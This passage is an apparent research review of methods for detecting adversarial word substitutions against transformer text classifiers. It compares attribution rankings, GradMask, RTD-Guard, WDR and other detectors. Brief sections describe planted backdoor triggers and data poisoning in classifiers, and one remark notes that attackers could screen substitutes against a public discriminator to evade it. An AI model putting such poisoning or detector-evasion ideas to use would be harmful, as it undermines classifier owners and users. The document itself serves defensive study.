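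Suppose the words of a review add up to a score of +3 for "positive", and the strongest word contributes +1.5. A backdoor trigger that contributes −20 brings the total to −17, and any reasonable ranking will put the trigger first. An attacker who instead swaps four words, lowering the score by 0.8 with each swap, brings the total to −0.2. That also flips the label, but the strongest untouched word may still have more influence than any of the substitutes.

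A backdoored classifier was also trained on thousands of examples containing its trigger, and it learned to respond to that trigger. The classifier that TextFooler attacks has learned no special response to the substitutes, and the attacker looks for words that it happens to handle badly. He et al. say they don't know whether their method would work even against backdoors that substitute words.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, objected that earlier tests with planted words covered only extreme cases, and built a milder one. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, changing 0.3% of the training set, and trained a GPT-2 classifier on the result. Inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. The name often changed the prediction, but the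 other words outweighed it in more than half of the reviews.

One attention head in the classifier's later layers gave these names more attention than random names and pushed the prediction towards the matching label. Eshuijs and colleagues used this finding to build a ranking that traces the decisions of individual heads back to the input words. Like the backdoor results, this suggests that attention in selected heads is more informative than attention averaged over all heads.

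Experimenters could also use names like these to imitate an adversarial attack more closely. They could plant several weak shortcuts, insert them one at a time until the label flipped, and check how many each ranking found. They would know how strongly each word affects the prediction, as in the backdoor tests, but no single word would determine it.

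## Whether finding the altered words helps to detect an attack

GPS masks the words it ranks highest, so a ranking that finds more of the altered words should give the detector better evidence. Tuck and Verma tested this by comparing the NDCG@20 of each ranking with the accuracy of the detector that used it. They had 72 pairs of numbers, one for each combination of three datasets, two classifiers, three attacks and four rankings.

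### The correlation with ranking quality

The table gives Spearman's correlation between NDCG@20 and detection accuracy for all 72 pairs, and for the 24 pairs that involve each attack or dataset.

| Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.365 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.655 |
| TextFooler | 0.517 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.103 |
| AG News | 0.903 |
| Yelp | 0.723 |
| IMDB | 0.255 |

Tuck and Verma conclude that accurate ranking directly helps in detecting word substitutions, while character edits work through a different mechanism. They report a correlation above 0.65 for word substitutions, but for TextFooler it is only 0.517.

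The near-zero correlation for DeepWordBug may only reflect the mixing of datasets. Every version of GPS detected DeepWordBug well on IMDB, where long reviews keep NDCG low. On AG News, detection was harder and NDCG was higher. Some invented numbers show what this does to a correlation:

| Dataset | NDCG of the four rankings | Accuracy of the four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Short news items | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90 |
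| Long reviews | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 |

Within each dataset, the better ranking always gives the better detector, so the correlation is 1, but across all eight pairs it is −0.52. The real results for AG News suggest something similar. A third of its pairs involve DeepWordBug, and a correlation of 0.903 would be hard to reach if ranking quality and accuracy were unrelated for those pairs.

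The low correlation for IMDB could have a similar cause, except that attacks are mixed together instead of datasets. The next table uses Tuck and Verma's accuracies to compare two gaps, in percentage points. The first is between the easiest attack to detect (DeepWordBug) and the hardest (BERT-Attack), averaged over rankings. The second is between the gradient and random versions, averaged over attacks.

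| Dataset | Gap between attacks | Gap between rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 7 | 11 | 0.903 |
| Yelp | 5 | 13 | 0.723 |
| IMDB | 21 | 9 | 0.255 |

On IMDB, accuracy depends much more on the attack than on the ranking, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between attacks. The length or complexity of IMDB reviews may weaken the link between localisation and detection, as Tuck and Verma suggest, but the correlation would be low even if the link were equally strong for every attack.

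A high correlation is hard to interpret because the experiment compares only four rankings. The same four appear in every dataset, so the 24 pairs are far from independent, and the reported significance levels overstate the evidence. The gradient norm generally has the best NDCG, followed by Grad-SAM, attention and random selection. Any other property that follows the same order would correlate with accuracy just as well.

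### Better detection without better localisation

Tuck and Verma's test of integrated gradients comes closer to separating finding the altered words from detecting the attack, because it changes a setting within a single method. They increased the number of gradient computations per text for TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with AG News.

| Computations | NDCG | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.803 | 0.878 |
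| 25 | 0.644 | 0.813 | 0.886 |
| 50 | 0.645 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.645 | 0.839 | 0.915 |

With 100 computations instead of 10, the ranking hardly improved, but the detector caught 92.0% of attacked texts, up from 82.4%, and its precision fell only from 0.785 to 0.772. The more accurate integration must have given the detector information other than the positions of the altered words. This may be information about the classifier's output, because integrated gradients over a whole text add up to the change in output from the baseline, and a finer approximation makes that sum more exact. However, the detector receives only the 20 highest-ranked words, so it could recover the output only roughly. The improvement also comes from a single combination, and some of it may be variation between training runs.

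Masking sensitivity, the signal Tuck and Verma designed GPS for, also depends very little on the ranking. With gradient-based selection, masking a word moved the representation of an attacked text on average 1.93 times as far as that of an original. The ratio was 1.91 for attention, 1.84 for Grad-SAM and 1.88 for random selection. Tuck and Verma infer that attacked texts are unstable in general, regardless of which words are masked.

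These ratios do not explain why some versions of GPS detect attacks better than others. Grad-SAM has the lowest ratio, yet in 17 of 18 combinations its detector was more accurate than the attention-based one. The BiLSTM may use the pattern of sensitivities across a text, which is lost in an average, or it may rely on the importance scores.

The detector also doesn't need a long list of words. Against BERT-Attack on RoBERTa, masking only five words gave over 98% of the performance that GPS reached with 50. The longer list includes at least as many of the altered words, but the extra words added almost nothing to detection.

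An experiment by Moon and colleagues shows that finding the most influential word can even make detection worse. Their search masks every token in turn and keeps the mask that changes the classifier's confidence most. With one masked token per text, the results on 100 pairs of attacked and original texts were:

| Token to mask | IMDB, AUROC | AG News, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm (GradMask) | 96.1% | 94.0% |
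| Largest change in confidence | 62.4% | 73.7% |

The search also finds a token with a large effect in many original texts. On AG News originals, the average squared change in confidence was about 0.41, compared with 0.03 for GradMask. A detector needs words whose masking affects attacked and original texts differently, which is often not true of the word with the largest effect.

Masking itself also disturbs a text. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, replaced the most important words of ordinary texts with an "unknown" token, one after another. The texts' average vectors moved away from those of the original dataset, and classifiers of similar quality reacted very differently. On a dataset of toxic comments, BERT and RoBERTa had F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but the share of texts whose prediction never changed during the masking was 9% for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa.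 GPS masks only one word at a time, which keeps its texts closer to ordinary ones, but part of each sensitivity may still be a reaction to the mask token. A threshold set for one classifier may therefore not suit another.

### Importance scores as a clue to confidence

The random version of GPS masks different words from the gradient version, and it also passes the BiLSTM importance scores that are all 1. Separating the effects of these two changes would take four detectors, one for each pairing of masking method and scores, but Tuck and Verma report results for only two. The accuracies below are averages over all 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack.

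| Words to mask | All scores set to 1 | Gradient scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.775 | not reported |
| Highest gradient norm | not reported | 0.885 |

The 11-point difference could come from better words, from informative scores or from both.

The gradient scores are informative because, with two classes, they all contain the factor $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, which is 300 times larger at 70% confidence than at 99.9%. AG News has four classes and therefore no exact common factor, but the rival classes' probabilities still add up to $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, so

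$$\left\|\nabla_{e_j}\ell\right\|_2 \le (1-p_{\hat{y}})\,\max_{k\neq\hat{y}}\left\|\nabla_{e_j}(z_{\hat{y}}-z_k)\right\|_2$$

A very confident prediction thus keeps every word's score small on AG News too, unless the logit gradients are unusually large.

The gradient scores should reveal the most about the classifier's confidence, followed by Grad-SAM's, while attention rollout and random selection should reveal little or nothing. Grad-SAM differentiates a logit, whose gradient lacks the factor $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, though its scores can still vary in size from text to text. The rollout scores of a text's tokens always average 1, however confident the classifier is. Average accuracy follows the same order, at 0.885 for gradient scores, 0.846 for Grad-SAM, 0.791 for attention rollout and 0.775 for random selection. NDCG follows it too, so the correlation between NDCG and accuracy does not distinguish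 between the two explanations.

Running the two missing detectors would answer most of the question. A simpler check would be to divide the gradient scores in each text by their sum, which removes their overall size but keeps their ranking. If accuracy stayed near 0.885, the words themselves would explain the result.

### How much confidence alone can do

The table compares Moon and colleagues' confidence-only detector with GradMask on PWWS attacks against RoBERTa. The last two columns give the share of original texts that each detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks.

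| Dataset | Confidence, AUROC | GradMask, AUROC | Confidence, false alarms | GradMask, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.2% | 95.4% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| AG News | 94.4% | 95.7% | 24.6% | 9.3% |
| SST-2 | 87.9% | 85.5% | 58.9% | 38.5% |

Detection using only the classifier's confidence comes close to GradMask on AUROC and beats it on SST-2, but it raises far more false alarms at the strict threshold. Masking high-gradient tokens evidently helps to distinguish attacked texts from original texts that the classifier is unsure about.

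Tuck and Verma did not include confidence among their baselines. Against TextFooler, their integrated-gradients detector reached an AUROC of at most 0.915 on AG News with RoBERTa. This is not directly comparable with the 94.4% for PWWS because the attacks differ, but it shows that a confidence baseline could be hard to beat.

There is some evidence that confidence is only part of the explanation. Confidence was a weak signal for the misspellings that Moon and colleagues tested on AG News with RoBERTa, but the gradient version of GPS still beat random selection by 11 points for DeepWordBug on the same dataset and classifier. However, the two attacks differ, and a misspelled word's score also depends on how many tokens the word contains.

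TextShield uses importance scores to detect attacks without masking any words. Shen and colleagues give its LSTMs four scores: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The table compares Tuck and Verma's reimplementation of TextShield with the gradient version of GPS on word substitutions, with results averaged over both attacks and both classifiers.

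| Dataset | TextShield | GPS, gradient version |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| Yelp | 0.856 | 0.881 |
| IMDB | 0.785 | 0.845 |

On AG News, masking added nothing to what a detector could get from importance scores. Masking seems to help on longer texts, but TextShield's original design uses only the first 128 tokens. If the reimplementation kept that limit, it left out a large part of most IMDB reviews. In Shen and colleagues' own tests on BERT, TextShield detected TextFooler attacks slightly better on IMDB (F1 score of 96.6%) than on AG News (95.1%).

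Its four scores also seem to complement one another. With a TextCNN classifier on AG News, removing the plain-gradient LSTM lowered the whole defence's accuracy on attacked texts by 6.4 to 8.9 points, depending on the attack. Removing one of the others lowered it by 2.5 to 7.4 points.

TextShield can also detect attacks that have no well-defined altered word. Shen and colleagues tested it on PAWS, which creates new sentences by scrambling words, so even an accurate ranking of individual words by influence could not fully locate the change. TextShield reached F1 scores of about 80% to 81% on three datasets, compared with 73% to 77% for the deletion-based detector WDR.

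### Transfer to other datasets, attacks and classifiers

If a GPS detector had learned only the typical size of gradients in one classifier, it should do badly on another. Tuck and Verma tested this by training the gradient version in one setting and applying it in another. They compare each result with the detector's score in the setting where it was trained, but some settings are easier than others. The table uses their F1 scores to compare each result with that of a detector trained in the test setting, which is fairer.

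| Tested on | Trained on the same | Trained on another |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.883 | 0.855 (IMDB) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.878 (Yelp) |
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.875 (BERT-Attack), 0.875 (DeepWordBug) |
| BERT-Attack | 0.844 | 0.839 (TextFooler), 0.649 (DeepWordBug) |
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.915 (TextFooler), 0.862 (BERT-Attack) |
| RoBERTa | 0.886 | 0.880 (DeBERTa) |
| DeBERTa | 0.852 | 0.827 (RoBERTa) |

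Moving a detector from one model to another usually lowered its score by less than three points. A detector trained on DeBERTa improved from 0.852 to 0.880 when moved to RoBERTa, which Tuck and Verma attribute to DeBERTa's larger size and richer attention mechanism. But a detector trained on RoBERTa itself scored 0.886, so attacks on RoBERTa are probably just easier to detect.

The detector loses little performance when moved from one classifier to another, so it probably does not depend on the exact scale of the gradients. It may still rely mainly on the classifier's confidence. The factor $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$ can vary several-hundredfold between texts, which may outweigh any difference in gradient scale between two classifiers. Low confidence after an attack is also likely to carry over from one dataset or classifier to another.

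### Using the ranking to save work

Even if localisation adds little accuracy, it can reduce the computation a detector needs. MLMD, from Zhang and colleagues, tries three replacements for every word, so a 215-word review needs 215 calls to the language model and 645 to the classifier. GradMLMD tests only the 30% of words with the largest gradient norms, which reduces these numbers to 65 and 195.

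Zhang and colleagues counted a word as skippable if at most one of its three replacements changed the label. On average, 86% of the words that the gradient ranking discarded were skippable, compared with at least about 70% expected by chance.

Suppose a text has 100 words, of which 30 are worth testing. GradMLMD discards 70 words, and about 10 of these (14%) are worth testing, so it keeps about 20 of the 30 useful words. Keeping 30 words at random would retain about 9 useful ones. If only 20 words were worth testing, GradMLMD would keep about 10 and random selection about 6. The gradient ranking is clearly better than chance in both cases, but by much less than one would expect from the 86% figure.

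Missing some of the altered words hardly affects detection. F1 fell by no more than half a point in most of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, and noticeably in only five. One of the larger drops was 1.1 points, for PWWS attacks against an LSTM on AG News.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to gradients. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of words that MLMD masks, without using gradients to choose them, and found little improvement beyond one half. They did not compare GradMLMD with masking a random 30% of words, which would show what the gradient ranking saves.

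### Replacing influential words and voting

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Integrated Gradients for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Moraliyage, Kulawardana and colleagues, 2025) proposes Explainability-Guided Vote. This method scores tokens with integrated gradients, replaces the most influential ones with synonyms to create several versions of the text, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for those versions. If the result differs from the original prediction, the text is probably an attack.

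An earlier detector, randomized substitution and vote, works in much the same way but chooses words at random, so comparing the two comes close to testing whether the ranking helps. Moraliyage and colleagues report accuracies for both on 27 combinations of dataset, classifier and word-substitution attack. The detector that ranks words was more accurate in 10 and the random one in 17, but the average difference was about 0.1 percentage points.

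A second measure, apparently the F1 score, favours the guided version in 24 of the 27 combinations. But the two versions may have been tested on different proportions of attacked texts, in which case neither their F1 scores nor their accuracies are strictly comparable. In one combination, the guided version has an accuracy of 91.1% and an F1 of 0.94, which is possible only if well over half of the test texts were attacked. The random version's accuracy of 92.2% and F1 of 0.92 are consistent with an even split between attacked and unattacked texts. Moraliyage and colleagues do not report how many of the replaced words the attacker had altered.

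### Detecting attacks from attention heads

A detector can also work without word scores. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) examine which of BERT's attention heads a prediction needs. They attach an adjustable gate to each of the 144 heads, freeze the rest of the network, and tune the gates on one text to support its predicted class. After ten rounds of tuning, they keep the heads whose gates opened furthest, usually between 20 and 40.

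Their detector uses three kinds of evidence: the gate values, the prediction after switching the middle layers' active heads off and inactive heads on, and the predictions of small classifiers attached to each layer. Its accuracy ranged from 72.6% to 91.8% across 10 language tasks and 11 types of attack. The table gives results for the four single-text tasks and the accuracy from gate values alone.

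| Dataset | All evidence | Gate values alone |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.7% | 82.9% |
| AG News | 91.8% | 83.1% |
| Yelp | 87.7% | 80.2% |
| IMDB | 81.2% | 74.5% |

Attention heads therefore contain evidence of an attack, even though GPS gained almost nothing from ranking words by attention rollout. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, so it discards the differences between heads that Biju and colleagues use.

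The classifier's confidence may also play a part here. Tuning the gates lowers the loss under the predicted class, and the gradient of that loss is larger when the classifier is unsure. Depending on the optimizer, the gates may therefore move further for uncertain texts. In line with this, exact gate values worked better than a record of which heads stayed active, with 90.7% accuracy against 85.6% on SST-2 and 81.2% against 73.8% on IMDB. Biju and colleagues did not compare their detector with one based on confidence alone.

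Some of the tested attacks delete words instead of replacing them. A detector can still recognize the altered text as an attack, but no ranking of the remaining words can identify the deleted one.

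## When influential words are not the altered words

Unaltered texts also have influential words. In "the worst film of the year", a good measure of influence should rank "worst" first, whether the reviewer wrote it or an attacker substituted it. Gradients and attention both describe how the classifier uses a word, but neither indicates whether the word was in the original text.

Moon and colleagues' brute-force search, which masks whichever token changes the classifier's confidence most, detected attacks much less well than GradMask. With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks on IMDB, the search wrongly flagged 73% of the original reviews, compared with 12% for GradMask. The search evidently did worse because many original reviews contain a word that affects the classifier's confidence as much as an attacker's substitute does.

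The effect is surprisingly large, though. The average squared change of 0.41 for AG News originals means that masking a single word lowered the predicted probability by more than 0.5 in at least a fifth of them. TextFooler usually has to replace about nine words to change the classification of such a text. Masking a word removes more information than replacing it with a synonym, but the gap is still large, and the test used only 100 pairs of texts.

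### Looking for words that seem out of place

*RTD-Guard*, published in March 2026, presents a detector that looks for words that don't fit their context. It relies on a language model called ELECTRA, which learns by spotting replaced words. As *ELECTRA* (2020) describes, a generator network fills masked positions in ordinary text with plausible tokens, and a second network, the discriminator, learns which tokens differ from the original. If $p_i$ is the discriminator's probability that token $i$ is a replacement, training minimizes

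$$-\sum_{i\ \text{replaced}} \log p_i \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{original}} \log (1 - p_i)$$

An attacker who substitutes synonyms replaces words much as the generator does, so the discriminator may detect the substitutes without having been trained on attacks. *BFClass* (2021) had already used this idea to find backdoor triggers.

RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest $p_i$ and submits the original and masked versions to the victim classifier. It then computes the same score as GradMask, the squared change in the predicted class's probability, and flags the text if the score exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a probability change of more than 0.3. The defender needs two queries and no gradients, attention weights or attacked texts.

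The table gives the AUROC for attacks on BERT, averaged over TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on grammar and fluency. FGWS is a detector based on word frequency.

| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| GradMask | 95.1% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| WDR | 96.6% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| FGWS | 79.9% | 81.9% | 82.8% |

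RTD-Guard beats GradMask in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, for example by 98.4% to 96.4% for TextFooler on AG News. Since both use the same score, the difference must come from which tokens they mask and how many. GradMask masked one token, or two for TF-adj, which were its best settings. RTD-Guard's lead doesn't depend on a very large discriminator, since it still beat GradMask in ten of the 12 combinations with the smallest ELECTRA model, which has 14 million parameters.

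GradMask's AUROC for BAE on AG News is 94.5% here, much higher than the 75.3% Moon and colleagues measured for BAE-R in the original tests against the same kind of classifier. The choice of original texts could explain the difference. Moon and colleagues compared each attacked text with its own original, and BAE-R succeeded on only 12% of items, presumably ones the classifier was already unsure about. If the newer benchmark includes originals on which the classifier is confident, detection is easier.

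RTD-Guard was also faster, taking 35 seconds for 2,444 news items, compared with 168 for GradMask. But one forward pass through the victim classifier took about 9 seconds for the whole set, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long. GradMask should therefore need about 36 seconds, so its slowness may be due to the implementation.

### Do gradients confuse altered words with meaningful ones?

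*RTD-Guard* argues that gradients pick out the altered words in attacked texts, but in original texts they pick out words that carry the meaning, such as sentiment adjectives. The discriminator's top choices in an original text are more often names, rare terms and connecting words, which the classifier usually doesn't need.

The results support this. As the number of masks increased, GradMask's F1 score fell, mainly because it flagged more original texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved. A backdoor experiment by He and colleagues also supports it, since deleting the three highest-gradient tokens from ordinary SST-2 texts reduced accuracy by 16.6 points.

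However, a few extra masks do little harm. Moon and colleagues measured the average squared change in RoBERTa's confidence with one to three masks:

| Masked tokens | IMDB, attacked | IMDB, original | AG News, attacked | AG News, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

Masking more words changes the classifier's output more on original texts, but the increase is far larger on attacked texts. On IMDB, going from one mask to three reduced false alarms from 14.3% to 8.6% at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. On SST-2, whose texts average about 20 words, false alarms rose slightly, from 38.5% to 40.9%. Mistaking influential words for altered ones therefore seems to matter mostly when a defender masks many words or the text is short.

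Part of GradMask's fall in F1 could also come from the threshold. More masks produce larger changes in every text, so a threshold that works for one mask will flag too many original texts when there are ten. If the comparison used the default threshold of 0.09 throughout, adjusting it for each number of masks would recover some of the lost F1.

### Does the flipped label spoil the ranking?

The attacker ranks words using the true label, but the defender has only the flipped one. RTD-Guard also objects that this mismatch severely degrades detection based on word importance.

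With two classes, using the true label instead of the predicted one cannot change how the gradient norm ranks words, because switching the label rescales every word's score by the same factor. GradMask would therefore mask exactly the same tokens on IMDB and Yelp if it used the true label. RTD-Guard still leads by about two points on IMDB and one point on Yelp, so something other than the choice of label must explain its advantage there.

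With four classes, the label used to compute gradients can change how the words are ranked. RTD-Guard's lead is largest on AG News, at about three points, so a small effect of this kind is possible. But Tuck and Verma also computed their gradients under the flipped label, and their ranking scored about twice the chance level of NDCG on AG News. Attention rollout uses no label, so the objection cannot apply to it, yet it ranked substitutions worse than gradients did.

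The label matters more for signed scores such as gradient times input. With two classes, switching the label reverses the sign of every word's contribution to the logit difference, which reverses the ranking. But a defender wants scores for the flipped label, because the substitutes should support it. Knowing the true label would help only a defender who looked for the words that most oppose it.

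A defender who knew the true label would still have to compute gradients on the altered text instead of the original. An experimenter could measure the effect of the label alone by ranking the words of attacked AG News items under the true and flipped labels and comparing the NDCG of the two rankings.

### Does RTD-Guard find the altered words?

The paper attributes RTD-Guard's success to precise localisation, but it doesn't report recall or NDCG, compare the discriminator with attention, or test character-level attacks. ELECTRA was trained on plausible replacements generated by a language model, so it is hard to predict how well it would find misspellings.

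In the paper, detection works about equally well whether the defender masks the chosen tokens, deletes them, replaces them with an "unknown" token or lets a language model refill them. For TextFooler on AG News, the AUROC stays between 97.6% and 98.4%. The paper presents this as evidence of localisation, but all four versions use the same tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that those tokens were the altered ones.

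The three attacked news items printed in the paper give a rough idea of localisation:

- An attacker changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The detector masked all or part of each new word, and also an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the item.
- In a story about an adoption, it masked parts of both altered words, "enact" and "Clockwork", and two stray punctuation marks.
- In an Olympic cycling report with 11 altered words, all five masks fell on altered words. The other six stayed in place, including "decorating" for "medal".

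Eleven of the 14 masks in these examples covered altered words, a very good result if the examples are typical. In the cycling report, five masks changed the prediction from Sci/Tech at 63% to the correct class, Sports, at 98%, even though the detector had missed more than half of the altered words. The substitutes in these examples are clumsy, however, and a careful attacker could run the same public discriminator and reject any word it flags.

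### Rare words

A simpler sign of substitution is word rarity, since attackers tend to replace words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this for attacks on RoBERTa in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. On IMDB, a typical word that PWWS replaced occurred about 1,000 times in the training set, while a typical substitute occurred about 80 times, or only about 150 when substitutes absent from the training set are excluded.

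The FGWS detector replaces every word below a frequency threshold with its most frequent synonym or near neighbour, if that word is more common than the original. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in the predicted class then falls by more than a set amount. The defender needs the classifier's confidences and word counts from its training data, but no gradients. Against PWWS attacks on IMDB, FGWS reached an F1 score of 82.3% and raised the classifier's accuracy on the altered texts from 41.0% to 75.4%.

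FGWS works less well when substitutes are common words. In the RTD-Guard comparison, it reached an AUROC of only 70% to 72% against BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model. Moon and colleagues also attacked classifiers that masked every word outside the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary. PWWS still reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from about 95% to 7.6% on one dataset and 30.8% on the other.

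However, avoiding rare words can weaken an attack. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words, attacks became much less successful because there were fewer candidates. Moon and colleagues' restriction was looser, since an attacker could still replace a very common word with a moderately common one.

Neither study measured how many of the altered words are rare enough for FGWS to select. Ranking words by rarity alone would be an easy baseline for localisation. It would probably do worse on news items, because even unaltered news text contains many rare names.

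### Removing words and watching the output

WDR measures influence directly. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace each word with an "unknown" token and compute the margin between the logit of the originally predicted class $\hat{y}$ and the highest other logit:

$$\text{WDR}_i = z_{\hat{y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - \max_{c \neq \hat{y}} z_c(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

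A negative value means that removing the word changes the prediction. In one of their examples, the attacker turned a review's "worst trash" into "tough trash" and its "sick joke" into "silly joke":

| Word removed | Original review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

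Removing the unaltered word "absolutely" from the attacked review lowers the margin by 3.23, almost as much as removing "worst" from the original. The size of the effect alone would make "absolutely" look suspicious, but the margin becomes negative only when one of the two substitutes is removed. This suggests that a detector should check whether the prediction flips as well as how far the margin moves.

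WDR sorts every word's score and passes the sorted scores to a trained classifier. It needs attacked texts for training and one query per word, but no access to the victim model's internals. It assumes that a few substitutes keep the prediction wrong, so it could miss an attack that spreads its effect over many words. Trained on PWWS attacks on AG News, WDR detected TextFooler attacks on the same dataset with an F1 score of 95.7%. On short film reviews it scored only 69% to 76%. Mosca and colleagues explain that ordinary words in a short text can matter as much as substitutes.

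WDR's success on AG News is another reason to be cautious about Moon and colleagues' brute-force result. Both methods remove one word at a time, so if removing a single word often changed the prediction for an original news item, WDR should have been poor at distinguishing originals from attacks. WDR also uses the sign of the margin and the scores of all the words, which may explain part of the difference.

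Shapley values refine the same measurement. A word's importance can depend on which other words are present, so its Shapley value averages the effect of adding it to every possible subset $S$ of the other words:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of words and $f$ is the classifier's output when only the words in the subset are present. The number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) uses an approximation called DeepSHAP, which uses the network's internals as well as its outputs.

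They trained detectors on the Shapley values of original texts and PWWS attacks, with a BiLSTM as the victim. The best F1 scores were 0.96 on IMDB, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2. Most attacked news items formed a single cluster, separate from the four topic clusters, which suggests that an attack leaves a characteristic pattern of influence. But the pattern depends on the dataset. A detector trained on SST-2 scored only 0.42 on IMDB, well below the 0.67 it would get by flagging every text.

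Huber and colleagues did not test transformers, and neither they nor Mosca and colleagues report where the altered words rank. Both methods could produce such rankings without further training because they already score every word.

### Training a model to recognize altered words

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports localisation figures for DISP. This method uses a BERT model trained on randomly generated misspellings and word replacements to label each token as altered or not. A second model then estimates the original word's meaning and picks a replacement. The discriminator needs no access to the victim classifier when it examines a text, but it relies on real attacks resembling its training examples.

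The table gives F1 scores for identifying the altered tokens, with a spell-checker for comparison. "Similar word" means one of the ten nearest neighbours of the original word in a set of word vectors.

| Alteration | SST-2, DISP | SST-2, spell-checker | IMDB, DISP | IMDB, spell-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Deleted letter | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
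| Swapped letters | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Random word | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Similar word | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The spell-checker found about 90% of the swaps and insertions, but on IMDB around 96% of the words it flagged were unaltered. DISP was far more precise, though it still had trouble with similar-word replacements, the closest of these alterations to a synonym attack. On IMDB it found 21% of them, and 20% of the tokens it flagged as such had actually been replaced this way. That is much better than chance in reviews averaging 262 words, but a defender relying on it would miss most of the substitutions.

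These scores are not comparable with recall@20 or NDCG, because DISP sets the number of words it flags and the alterations differ from TextFooler's. Many of these alterations didn't change the prediction. BERT still classified about 86% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, down from 94%. A ranking by influence is unlikely to put such harmless alterations near the top, but a token discriminator can still find them.

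A detector can also combine how unusual a word is with how much it influences the prediction. AttDef, Li and colleagues' backdoor defence, screens texts with ELECTRA and uses attribution to find the trigger words. The screening removed many false alarms but also missed some poisoned texts. A similar method for adversarial substitutions could keep the tokens that ELECTRA flags and rank them by gradient norm. This could exclude "worst" in an unaltered review, because the word fits its context, and rank an unusual name low if the name has little effect on the prediction. It would miss any substitute that reads naturally, so the test would be whether the combined ranking finds more altered words than gradient norm alone.
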